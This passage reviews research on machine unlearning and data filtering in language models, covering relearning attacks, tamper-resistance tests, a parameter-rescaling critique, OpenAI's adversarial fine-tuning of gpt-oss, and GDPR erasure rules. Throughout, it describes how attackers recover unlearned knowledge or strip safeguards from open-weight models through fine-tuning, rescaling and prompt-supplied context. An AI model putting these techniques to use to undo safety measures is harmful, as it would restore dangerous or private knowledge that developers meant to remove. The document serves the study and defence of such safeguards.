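Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, start from a guess about why relearning spreads. Perhaps ordinary unlearning adds one shared mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set, and further training on any part of the set switches it off. Their method tries to create several mechanisms instead. It divides the forget set into parts, say A, B and C, and proceeds in stages:

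1. unlearn A while preserving B and C;
2. unlearn A and B while preserving C;
3. unlearn all of them.

The first stage forces the model to suppress A separately from the rest. If an attacker later trains the model on B, that training should remove the suppression that B shares with other parts but leave the first-stage suppression of A in place.

In a toy task, a simple classifier learned to label groups of points on a plane and then unlearned two sets of them, A and B. After ordinary unlearning, retraining on B brought accuracy on A back to 93 per cent. After layered unlearning, it brought accuracy on A back to only 30 per cent. Layered unlearning had no benefit in the other direction, as retraining on A restored accuracy on B to 96 per cent.

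Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues found the same one-way protection in Zephyr when they combined their method with RMU. Training on B restored C but not A. With SimNPO, the benefit was weaker but more even between the two directions. They considered only models that lost at most 10 per cent of their accuracy on general questions, which avoids the problem with TAR.

They also found a stronger attack on their own method. The first tests retrained the model on multiple-choice questions from part of the forget set. Retraining on raw text about the same subjects instead raised the accuracy recovered from models with ordinary RMU by an average of 5 per cent. With the layered version, recovered accuracy rose by 10 per cent for attacks that started from a later part and aimed at an earlier one. These were the attacks the layers had helped against, and some resistance remained.

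An attacker with material from A can still undo all the layers, and the last part has little protection against any attacker. A company that deletes personal data as requests arrive would follow roughly the same order without planning to, because it would unlearn the first people's data while the model still held everyone else's. If the method works the same way for personal data, data from earlier requests would be better protected than data from later ones.

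### Moving the weights further away

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that predicts which unlearned networks will relearn. One candidate was the distance between the weights before and after unlearning, ‖θ_U − θ_0‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The methods least resistant to relearning had moved the weights only a short way, while more resistant methods had moved them further.

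The second candidate was what happens between the two networks. Take a mixture of their weights,

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_0 + αθ_U,

and let α go from 0 to 1. Halfway between the original and the retrained reference network, accuracy collapses. Between the original and the network unlearned with SCRUB there was no such barrier, which suggests that unlearning had left the network in the same region of possible weights.

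They turned these observations into defences. The simplest adds random noise to every weight, then trains on the retained images to repair the damage. Another directly rewards distance from the original weights, and a third tries to create a barrier. The first two were much more resistant than the earlier methods, whether the attacker had none, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images. The third was less resistant; it produced a high barrier but kept the weights close to the originals, so distance seems to predict resistance better than the barrier does. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

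Siddiqui and colleagues tested these defences themselves, on several image datasets and two sizes of network. Applying them to language models would not be simple. Repairing the damage requires training on the retained data, and for a large language model one full pass over that data takes about as much computation as the original training. A developer would have to use a small sample and accept more damage. A large change in the weights also does not prove that knowledge has been removed, since the weights can change a lot without affecting what the network computes, for instance by swapping the positions of its internal units.

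Hu and colleagues make a related claim about language models, that unlearning with LoRA makes relearning easier because it alters the model less. Their scores support this only weakly. Ratings for WMDP answers returned to between 5.1 and 5.2 after LoRA unlearning, and to between 5.0 and 6.2 after unlearning that changed all the weights.

### Varying the questions before unlearning

If unlearning suppresses stock phrases more than the names it targets, a developer can remove those phrases from the forget set. Before unlearning, Yoon, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in TOFU's forget set in many forms, a step they call syntactic diversification. This cut the average similarity between the forget set and the attacker's questions from 0.45 to 0.22. The loss ratio settled near 1, meaning that unlearning now suppressed the names about as much as the words around them.

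They then repeated the relearning attack with full-name questions about other authors. After ordinary gradient ascent, the names came back quickly, even after long unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning with the varied questions, no name returned at any point during relearning. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, which left more of its other knowledge intact. Its combined score, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved from 0.16 to 0.31 for the authors it should remember and from 0.40 to 0.49 for real authors.

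A score of 0.31 is still low for facts the model was supposed to keep, so this form of gradient ascent remained destructive. The test also reused attack questions that had worked before the defence existed. An attacker who knows about the defence could vary his own questions in the same way. In the editing experiments by Patil and colleagues, protection against rewording covered only the wordings the developer had edited. Suppressing the name should generalize better, but testing that would require an attacker who adapts to the defence.

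### Changing the less prominent directions

The newest of these defences dates from May 2026. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the internal values of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model vary most when it reads the forget set. A few dominant directions account for nearly all the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest.

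Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change there. It reversed much less of the change along the minor directions. Under simplifying assumptions, Xiao, Xu and colleagues derive that the share reversed after T steps of further training is roughly

1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T),

where σ_k² is the variance along direction k and c is a constant. Suppose an attack has reversed 99 per cent of the change along one direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the formula gives only 4.5 per cent, and the attacker would need a hundred times as many steps to reach 99. By itself, then, the formula describes a higher cost and not a barrier. Xiao, Xu and colleagues add a separate argument that the training signal along minor directions largely averages out, so that even unlimited training would not restore them reliably.

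Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the internal values before it calculates the unlearning loss:

P(h) = h − Σ_k ⟨h, v_k⟩ v_k.

Here h is the list of internal values, the v_k are the dominant directions, and ⟨h, v_k⟩ measures how much of h lies along v_k. The loss then acts mainly on what remains of h.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger introduced a test in which researchers unlearn a set of facts, train the model on 80 per cent of them, and measure its accuracy on the other 20 per cent. The two parts share as little information as possible, which reduces the risk that the training gives the answers away. According to Xiao and colleagues, Deeb and Roger recovered more than 88 per cent of the knowledge that the leading unlearning methods had apparently removed.

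The table shows percentage results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that pushes the output of the feed-forward steps away from its original direction. CIR is an earlier defence that removes dominant directions from the weight updates rather than from the loss.

| Method | After unlearning | After further training | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
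| No unlearning | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU with both | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

With the best combination, a model trained on four-fifths of the forgotten material answered only 31.6 per cent of the remaining questions correctly, where guessing would give 25. It also kept almost all of its general knowledge. TAR had resisted retraining too, but the model's writing lost fluency.

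However, most of the improvement comes from CIR. When each method was added separately to MLP Breaking, CIR lowered the score after further training by 18.6 points and MCU lowered it by 3.8. Adding MCU to CIR lowered it by another 5.6 points. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after the attack, which shrank from 17.0 to 5.7 points when they added MCU. About half of that reduction arises because the model with both methods had a higher score before the attack.

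The method's own developers measured these figures, using an attacker who holds four-fifths of the forget set. Such an attacker is realistic for published knowledge, but may also hold the remaining fifth. For private data, the test is probably harsher than real conditions, because a stranger looking for one phone number is unlikely to have four-fifths of the other deleted records.

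## Leaving the data out of training, as a comparison

A developer can also remove the texts on a topic before training, so that the model has no knowledge of it to suppress or relearn. This produces a retrained reference model for a whole topic, which the relearning experiments on WMDP lacked. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models and measured how much additional training they could withstand.

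### Filtering out a topic

O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the biology that WMDP tests, a stand-in for more dangerous knowledge, from the training data. They had a language model list technical terms from papers on this biology, and kept 6,178 terms that were especially common in those papers. Their strong filter drops every document that contains two or more of these terms. It removed 8.4 per cent of the 410 million documents in the main training set and 9.4 per cent of a smaller set for the final stage of training. The weak filter does the same to the main set, but in the final stage it uses a small classifier to check the flagged documents and keeps about half of them. Even the most elaborate version added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

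In tests, the list of terms flagged 98 per cent of the documents on the topic. It also flagged a lot of harmless text, and in a mixed sample only 44 per cent of the flagged documents were on the topic.

All the models, including the unfiltered one used for comparison, have the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models were trained twice on a small part of their text to reach that total.

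Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent on WMDP's questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, with 1,076 questions, the model doesn't see the options, and the experimenters compare the probabilities it gives to each answer. Guessing would score 25 per cent on both tests. The last column of the table averages four general benchmarks.

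| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Options hidden (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

When the options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice they scored nine or ten points above guessing, perhaps because they knew general biology or because the options still contained clues. But the unfiltered model had learned only a little of the topic, and filtering lowered its scores by eight to twelve points. For comparison, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scores 65 and 46 per cent on the same tests. A stronger model might work out more of the missing material from the data that remains.

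### Ten thousand steps of further training

The main attack trained the models for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens on the collection of papers that WMDP's questions came from. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored below the unfiltered model. Models protected by circuit breaking (the rerouting method RR) returned to the unfiltered level after a small part of this training.

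A second attack, using ordinary Wikipedia text, didn't raise the filtered models' scores but quickly undid circuit breaking. The filtered models provide the control that the earlier WMDP experiments lacked. Wikipedia text didn't teach the subject to models that lacked it, so the model with circuit breaking must have kept the knowledge.

The main attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time, and point out that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, though part of that paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, EleutherAI, which trained the models, claims only that filtering makes them resistant to such attacks.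 It doesn't expect filtering to withstand an attacker with unlimited good data, but hopes it will be enough against people who have little.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports a far lower figure. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to 1.03 billion parameters, then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly one three-thousandth of the text in the main attack by O'Brien and colleagues. Glarou and Jaggi chose the fastest training schedule for each model, and learning to predict the wording of medical papers is probably much easier than learning to answer questions about them. Any figure for resistance therefore depends heavily on what counts as recovery.

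The effect of scale on filtering is also unclear. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, larger filtered models were no more resistant than small ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for protein models, where recovery became harder as the models grew. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents and improves with scale, but recommends against relying on it alone.

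### When the prompt contains the answer

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtered models could use the missing knowledge when given it in the prompt. They had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model with it. The tiger argument of Shumailov and colleagues predicts this result, though the prompt in this test contained the whole answer, which an attacker would first have to find.

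Circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the abstract. But the researchers got past every combination of defences by training the models further and then supplying the abstract.

### Knowing nothing and learning slowly

O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that filtered models may resist further training because the information isn't there. In the October 2026 preprint *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argue that missing information can't by itself guarantee resistance. Resistance depends on how a model changes when somebody trains it, rather than on what it reveals when released.

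They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when two things are statistically independent. Resistance is a number of training updates. If θ_t stands for the weights after t updates and L for the average loss on the attacker's examples, the recovery time is

τ(θ) = the smallest t for which L(θ_t) ≤ ε,

where ε is the loss at which the attack counts as successful. A guarantee based on information alone would be a rule B that turns the amount of information I into a minimum recovery time, so that B(I) ≤ τ(θ) for every model with that amount.

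The first step of the argument is that developers can write the same model with different weights. When a transformer's attention step compares two tokens, it multiplies a "query" by a "key", and each comes from its own weight matrix. If someone multiplies all the query weights by a number α and divides all the key weights by α, every product stays the same. So does every answer the model gives, and so does the information in it. Training, however, proceeds differently. Reduce the two matrices to single numbers a and b, and suppose the loss depends only on their product, with slope g. An update with step size η changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga. After the rescaling, the same update, converted back to the original units, makes the changes

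Δa = −ηgb / α² and Δb = −ηga · α².

With α = 10, the query part learns 100 times slower and the key part 100 times faster. Rosati and colleagues call each way of writing the model a parameterization.

An attacker can rescale a downloaded model in one pass over the weights, without data or training. B is the same for every rescaled version, so it can't guarantee more updates than the fastest version needs. That guarantee would still be useful if even the fastest version needed many updates.

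The second step is an example in which a model learns the right answer in one update, starting from zero information. Let the input X be +1 or −1, let the right answer be X, and let the model output aX, released with a = 0. The model outputs zero for every input, so its output contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its slope at a = 0 is −1, so one update with step size 1 sets a to 1 and makes the model right every time. Therefore, no rule that covers this model can guarantee that learning the answer takes more than one update when the information is zero.

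Two models can give the same outputs even when gradient descent can teach only one of them the right answer. If the model outputs abX instead, the weights (0, 1) and (0, 0) both give zero for every input. One update from (0, 1) reaches the right answer, but gradient descent never moves from (0, 0) because both slopes are zero there.

The claim is a universal guarantee, so one counterexample is enough to refute it, even a contrived one. In this example, the input already contains the answer, and the model only has to learn to output it. We shouldn't expect a language model to learn virology in one update.

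Rosati and colleagues also describe the reverse case, where the information survives but barely affects the output. A model with a single weight, starting at zero, trains once on a secret Y that is +1 or −1, and then m times on harmless examples whose answer is zero. With step size η, the weight ends at η(1 − η)^m · Y. For η = 0.1 and 50 harmless examples, that is about 0.0005 · Y. The output is practically zero, but anyone who can read the weight can tell the secret from its sign.

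### Rescaling the filtered model

To test the argument on real models, Rosati and colleagues took the unfiltered and strongly filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released. They trained each on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions, with 293 updates, and kept 100 questions for testing. They ran each model in its original form and in one rescaled form, chosen to speed up the filtered model and slow down the unfiltered one. The table gives averages over three runs, except the number of updates, which is a median.

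| Model | Updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions (%) | Final score, new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 225 | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 125 | 69.3 | 54.0 |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling also made the unfiltered model slower than the original filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* and its apparent cause are "simply artifacts of the parameterization".

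The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. By the paper's own argument, the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each model, but the experiment didn't include a sped-up version of the unfiltered model, which might have pulled ahead again. On new questions, where memorized answers can't help, the rescaled filtered model still trailed by six points, though 100 questions and three runs are too few to tell whether that gap is real.

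The slowed unfiltered model is also an odd example of resistance, because an attacker would skip the training and just ask it the questions. Rescaling leaves its answers unchanged, and O'Brien and colleagues measured its score on all the questions at 53 per cent before any attack. Its final score of 42.7 per cent suggests that training in this form damaged the model.

The attack also used only a few hundred updates on quiz questions, whereas the original used 10,000 on scientific papers. In their original forms, the two models reached 60 per cent only 25 updates apart, which is the interval between measurements, so this attack barely reproduces the advantage it was used to explain away. The formula for the rescaled updates is exact only for plain gradient descent, and other training methods would need their own analysis.

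As Rosati and colleagues also say in their discussion, the result limits what filtering can certify but doesn't show that filtering is useless. The experiment does show that a change that takes little effort and isn't visible in the model's answers can considerably shift the measured resistance. Future tests of filtered models should let the attacker make this change.

O'Brien and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly. EleutherAI had never claimed that filtering guaranteed resistance, and in the earlier blog post it had invited other researchers to look for conditions under which filtering is less resistant than its own tests suggested.

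### What this means for unlearned models

Glarou and Jaggi provide separate evidence that resistance to relearning depends on more than leaving data out. They trained some models on the same filtered text but paused at intervals to apply gradient ascent to part of the removed medical text. At 1.03 billion parameters, these models needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone, even though they had processed some of the removed documents. Applying RMU after training instead raised the number of tokens needed only from 0.10 to 0.15 million.

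Rosati and colleagues found something similar in a very small BERT model that they had made unlearn the distinction between two categories of news. The model took 252 updates on average to relearn the distinction. A version they had never trained on the task learned it in 75, but it was also worse at the rest of the task, so the two aren't strictly comparable. In a single run, rescaling cut the unlearned model's recovery time from 280 updates to 25.

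Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that an edit or unlearning method has removed knowledge. Even a comparison with a control model that lacks the knowledge depends on the parameterization the attacker chooses.

### A private number and a public topic

The recovery time in the critique assumes that the attacker has examples with the right answers. The stranger who wants the woman's phone number has no such examples, so if the number was left out of the training data, his chances of recovering it from the model have a fixed limit.

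Let N be the number, Θ the released weights and A everything else the stranger uses, including any text on which he trains the model. If Θ and A together are independent of N, then for any procedure g that he runs,

Pr[g(Θ, A) = N] ≤ the highest probability that any one number had to begin with.

If N is a seven-digit number with all values equally likely, each guess has a one in ten million chance of being right. This holds even if the procedure g includes rescaling, reading activations and any amount of further training, because none of these can create information about N. Rosati and colleagues note that their results do not affect this kind of limit.

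So for a private fact, real absence from the training data is a security boundary, but for a public topic it only removes the adversary's head start. The absence must be complete, because a second copy of the woman's number breaks the boundary, and so does an address that implies the area code. A model may still learn little virology if a filter misses 2 per cent of the documents on it, but if the filter misses the one page with the woman's number, the model may learn the number. Edits and unlearning have a harder task, because they must make the weights independent of the number after training on it has already changed them. No method tested so far has been shown to do this.

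### A request that comes after training

Filtering can't help the woman if she asks for deletion after the model has been trained. The company would have to remove the page and train again from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 hours of processor time for one training run, or five days on 128 high-end graphics processors, and the computing contract for all their runs cost 476,000 dollars. Their models are small and less capable than others of their size. A company with a much larger model could hardly retrain it for every request.

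A developer could collect removal requests and leave the pages they cover out of its next model's training data. But if it has already published the current model's weights, the copies on other people's machines will still contain whatever that model learned about the people who made the requests.

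## What developers and public bodies rely on when weights are released

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It had filtered some dangerous material out of their training data, but its case for releasing them did not depend on the models lacking any particular knowledge.

OpenAI reused its existing filters to target material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Casper and colleagues cite the company's own research as evidence that this filtering was ineffective, in contrast to the more successful filtering by O'Brien and colleagues. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the method matter, but methods are hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed.

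### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

OpenAI based its main argument on a different experiment. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player must break into a test system.

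The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" in both fields on its own scale for dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety committee reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" even after fine-tuning with the company's best training tools. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the release may have slightly increased the biological abilities available in open models.

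This argument doesn't depend on a security boundary. OpenAI assumed that an attacker could retrain the model freely, and tested how dangerous the result would be. Because the model could browse the web during the biology training, the test also covered attackers who supply knowledge the model lacks, which a test of the model's memory alone would not have done.

The argument covers only two kinds of misuse and has no bearing on whether the model can reveal someone's phone number. The result also depends on how good OpenAI's attack was. Casper and colleagues note that a little further training, or letting a model reason for longer, can raise its abilities well above the advertised level. Someone may find a better way to raise them after the release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

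The argument that a model is harmless even in the wrong hands will also stop working as open models improve. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap also holds for dangerous abilities, developers of open-weight models will soon be unable to make this argument. They would then have to withhold the weights, accept the risk, or show that a safeguard inside the model survives an attack.

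### How many other developers report such a test

In a paper that appeared in March 2026, Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. Six of the ten developers mentioned curating training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported a tampering test, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. None of the ten developers mentioned tamper-resistant training, the category in which Casper and colleagues discuss unlearning.

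The survey covers only what developers wrote, so some may have run tests or used unlearning without reporting it. But a developer who regarded unlearning as a guarantee would have good reason to mention it, and the survey contains no sign that any of these ten regarded it that way.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Z.AI first let selected security partners evaluate the model in a controlled setting, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This was more cautious than publishing everything on the first day, but the description doesn't mention adversarial fine-tuning, so it isn't evidence that Z.AI ran a test like OpenAI's.

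Z.AI employees helped write the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Elsewhere in it, they call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". It would therefore be reasonable to ask Z.AI whether GLM-5.3 went through such a test and, if it did, to ask the company to publish the results.

### Policy documents on unlearning

Researchers who advise governments and companies are interested in unlearning but don't treat it as proven. The most hopeful are Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, who wrote *Beyond the Binary* (2025) for a Brussels think tank shortly before the gpt-oss release. They call unlearning "an important frontier" that could erase dangerous knowledge while preserving useful abilities. They also say the method is at an early stage, and that it is unclear whether it can work at scale or withstand reactivation and adversarial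 retraining.

Özcan and colleagues mainly propose that developers should publish weights only when credible evidence shows they can manage the risks. By this standard, unlearning can't yet justify releasing a dangerous model. They also describe TAR, the defence trained against simulated attacks, as promising because it resists removal while leaving the model effective for its intended uses. In tests by Che and colleagues, TAR's model could hardly write fluent text, so the results support the claim about resistance much more strongly than the claim about effectiveness.

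Bengio and colleagues are more guarded, writing that unlearning can make models "substantially safer" but that researchers have found the effect hard to make robust, and that it can damage other abilities. Their summary describes the method as both suppressing and removing harmful capabilities, a difference that matters much more once the weights are public. They don't recommend particular policies, and they list how well safeguards for open models work in practice among the main gaps in the evidence.

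Tse and colleagues are the most sceptical. They write that unlearning techniques have obscured hazardous knowledge rather than removed it, and that attackers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. They add that even if unlearning worked, a user could supply the knowledge in the prompt. They consider filtering the training data one of the most durable defences, though not enough by itself.

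They therefore sort models for release into green, yellow and red zones. A model belongs in the green zone only if the risk is acceptable both for the published version and for versions that others have stripped of safeguards or retrained for harm. OpenAI made a similar argument for gpt-oss. They recommend staged or restricted access in the yellow zone and no release in the red zone. Under these rules, a developer can't move a model into the green zone with an edit or unlearning that a user could reverse.

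Casper and colleagues give the most specific estimate of how much fine-tuning such safeguards withstand. Attackers have often undone unlearning within dozens of fine-tuning steps. Developers of new defences tend to report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but the best of these defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

This comparison between developers' claims and outside tests is more informative than the number of steps, because the compute per step varies with the amount of text, and rescaling experiments by Rosati and colleagues show that an attacker can change how many steps are needed. Several newer defences also lack outside tests, so a better one may already exist. But Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

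Some researchers have proposed editing models to teach them false information about dangerous procedures, so that a model gives a useless answer instead of none. Casper and colleagues say this could supplement refusal training and unlearning, but that such edits still generalize poorly, are hard to apply at scale, and can change related beliefs.

### When weak protection is still useful

Most people who download a model never try to break its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues point out that many lack the skill or motivation, and that the main worry is the highly motivated minority. Tse and colleagues make a similar case for filters that a developer ships alongside the weights. Anyone can switch these filters off, but they prevent accidents, discourage unsophisticated users, and give other companies something to build on. Knowledge edits and unlearning are at least harder to switch off than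 a separate filter.

Running and retraining the largest open models take a lot of computing power and expertise, so fewer people can attack them directly. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that several imperfect measures can together reduce harm substantially.

Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. They point out, however, that a single skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users can then download and run.

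A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let s be the share of people seeking the forbidden knowledge who can restore it themselves, and let r be the share of the others who find a copy that someone else has restored. The protection then stops

(1 − s)(1 − r)

of them. Suppose that s is 5 per cent. If nobody publishes a restored copy, the protection stops 95 per cent. If someone does, and 80 per cent of the others find it, the protection stops only 19 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a developer should worry about restored copies at least as much as about the difficulty of the first attack.

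They also make the protection depend more on the websites that distribute models. Bengio and colleagues regard removing a model from such sites as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, although determined ones can still find copies elsewhere. In the example, if takedowns cut the share of users who find a restored copy from 80 to 40 per cent, the protection stops 57 per cent of users instead of 19. Takedowns help only if the official version has some protection left, since otherwise nobody needs a restored copy.

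Partial protection works differently for private facts. Few people want any particular woman's phone number, so someone is unlikely to restore a model's deleted knowledge just to find it. An edit that takes an afternoon to reverse might be enough to deter a stranger. However, someone could reverse all of a company's deletions at once and publish the restored model. A low average rate of misuse also does little to protect the woman if the one person who tries is the person she fears.

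Protection can also weaken without an attacker. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened models' safety training. Unlearning may have the same problem, since Hu and colleagues brought back memorized passages using text that didn't contain them. A company that adapts a published model for its own customer service might therefore undo a deletion it didn't know about.

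Weak protection still has some value, but it becomes harmful if a developer uses it to justify publishing a model that would otherwise stay private. Casper and colleagues warn that without shared tampering tests, developers have an incentive to use superficial safeguards to do well on evaluations. If a developer would publish the same model anyway, adding unlearning will usually help, as long as it does little damage to the model and nobody mistakes it for a guarantee.

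### Erasure under European law

In the European Union, the woman's request falls under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). She can require a company to erase her personal data without undue delay on several grounds, for example if the company no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that she has withdrawn. Exceptions include freedom of expression and some kinds of research. The GDPR does not define erasure, so Article 17 leaves open what a company has to do to a model's weights.

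The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, when an AI model counts as anonymous. This matters because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the Board answered that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It qualifies only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

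This is much closer to a security boundary than to a promise that the model won't normally reveal the data. The Board also accepts that a regulator may judge a publicly available model differently from one only a company's employees can use, because an unknown number of people may attack the public model in unknown ways.

By this reasoning, a company that has edited an open-weight model should find it hard to show that the woman's number is gone. Entering a question in unusual tokens, reading the model's middle layers, or briefly training it further takes modest skill and equipment, so a regulator could well count all three as means that someone is reasonably likely to use. If any of them recovers the number, the model still contains her data in the relevant sense. If all three fail, the company has some evidence that the number is gone, but a better attack might still recover it.

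The Board suggests letting people report that a model has reproduced their data, so that the developer can consider suitable unlearning techniques. It lists this among the measures that could help a developer justify using personal data, but does not conclude that a developer who does this has fulfilled Article 17. It also notes that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete some or all of the training data, or the model itself, as long as the order is proportionate.

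In 2025, the French regulator, CNIL, issued more practical guidance. CNIL treats retraining as the way to honour a request that concerns the model itself, but accepts that this may be disproportionate. In that case, a developer may be able to rely on other measures, such as robust filters on the model's output. This compromise is sensible for a hosted chatbot, but not for a model whose weights are public.

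No European regulator appears to have ruled that an edit or unlearning counts as erasure. A regulator might still accept either method in a particular case, especially if retraining would cost millions and the remaining risk is small. That decision would rest on what the law can reasonably require of a company, so it would not show that the weights no longer contained the number.

### Copies of the earlier weights

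Even if the developer perfectly deletes the woman's number from the model, the number remains in the copies of the earlier weights that people have already downloaded, and in many of the models built from them. The developer can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues note, can't guarantee that anyone will switch to it.

When a company has to erase personal data it has made public, Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform others who are processing the data. Article 19 also requires it to tell those who received the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Neither article requires the company to delete copies on other people's computers or gives it a way to do so.

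Even passing on the message is difficult, because the company usually doesn't know who has the model. Tracing the models derived from it is still impractical on a large scale. Casper and colleagues estimate that current methods would need millions of pairwise comparisons to map the models on Hugging Face, the largest site of this kind, and those methods don't yet handle models made by combining several others. Responsibility for a version that someone else has modified is also unsettled.

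Releasing a corrected version can even make things worse for the person whose data the developer changed, because comparing the new weights with the old ones may identify her, as in the attack by Sun and colleagues. A company would do better to group many deletions into one full retraining. The new weights would not reveal individual requests in this way, though anyone could still compare the two models' answers.

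Limiting access at first makes mistakes easier to correct. Özcan and colleagues suggest verified-access programmes for the most capable models, modelled on biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank, which share data only with approved researchers who meet security standards. A company using such a programme would know whom to ask to delete the old weights. It could also test for leaks and handle the first removal requests before releasing the model publicly. This would help the woman only if she learned before the public release that the model could output her number.
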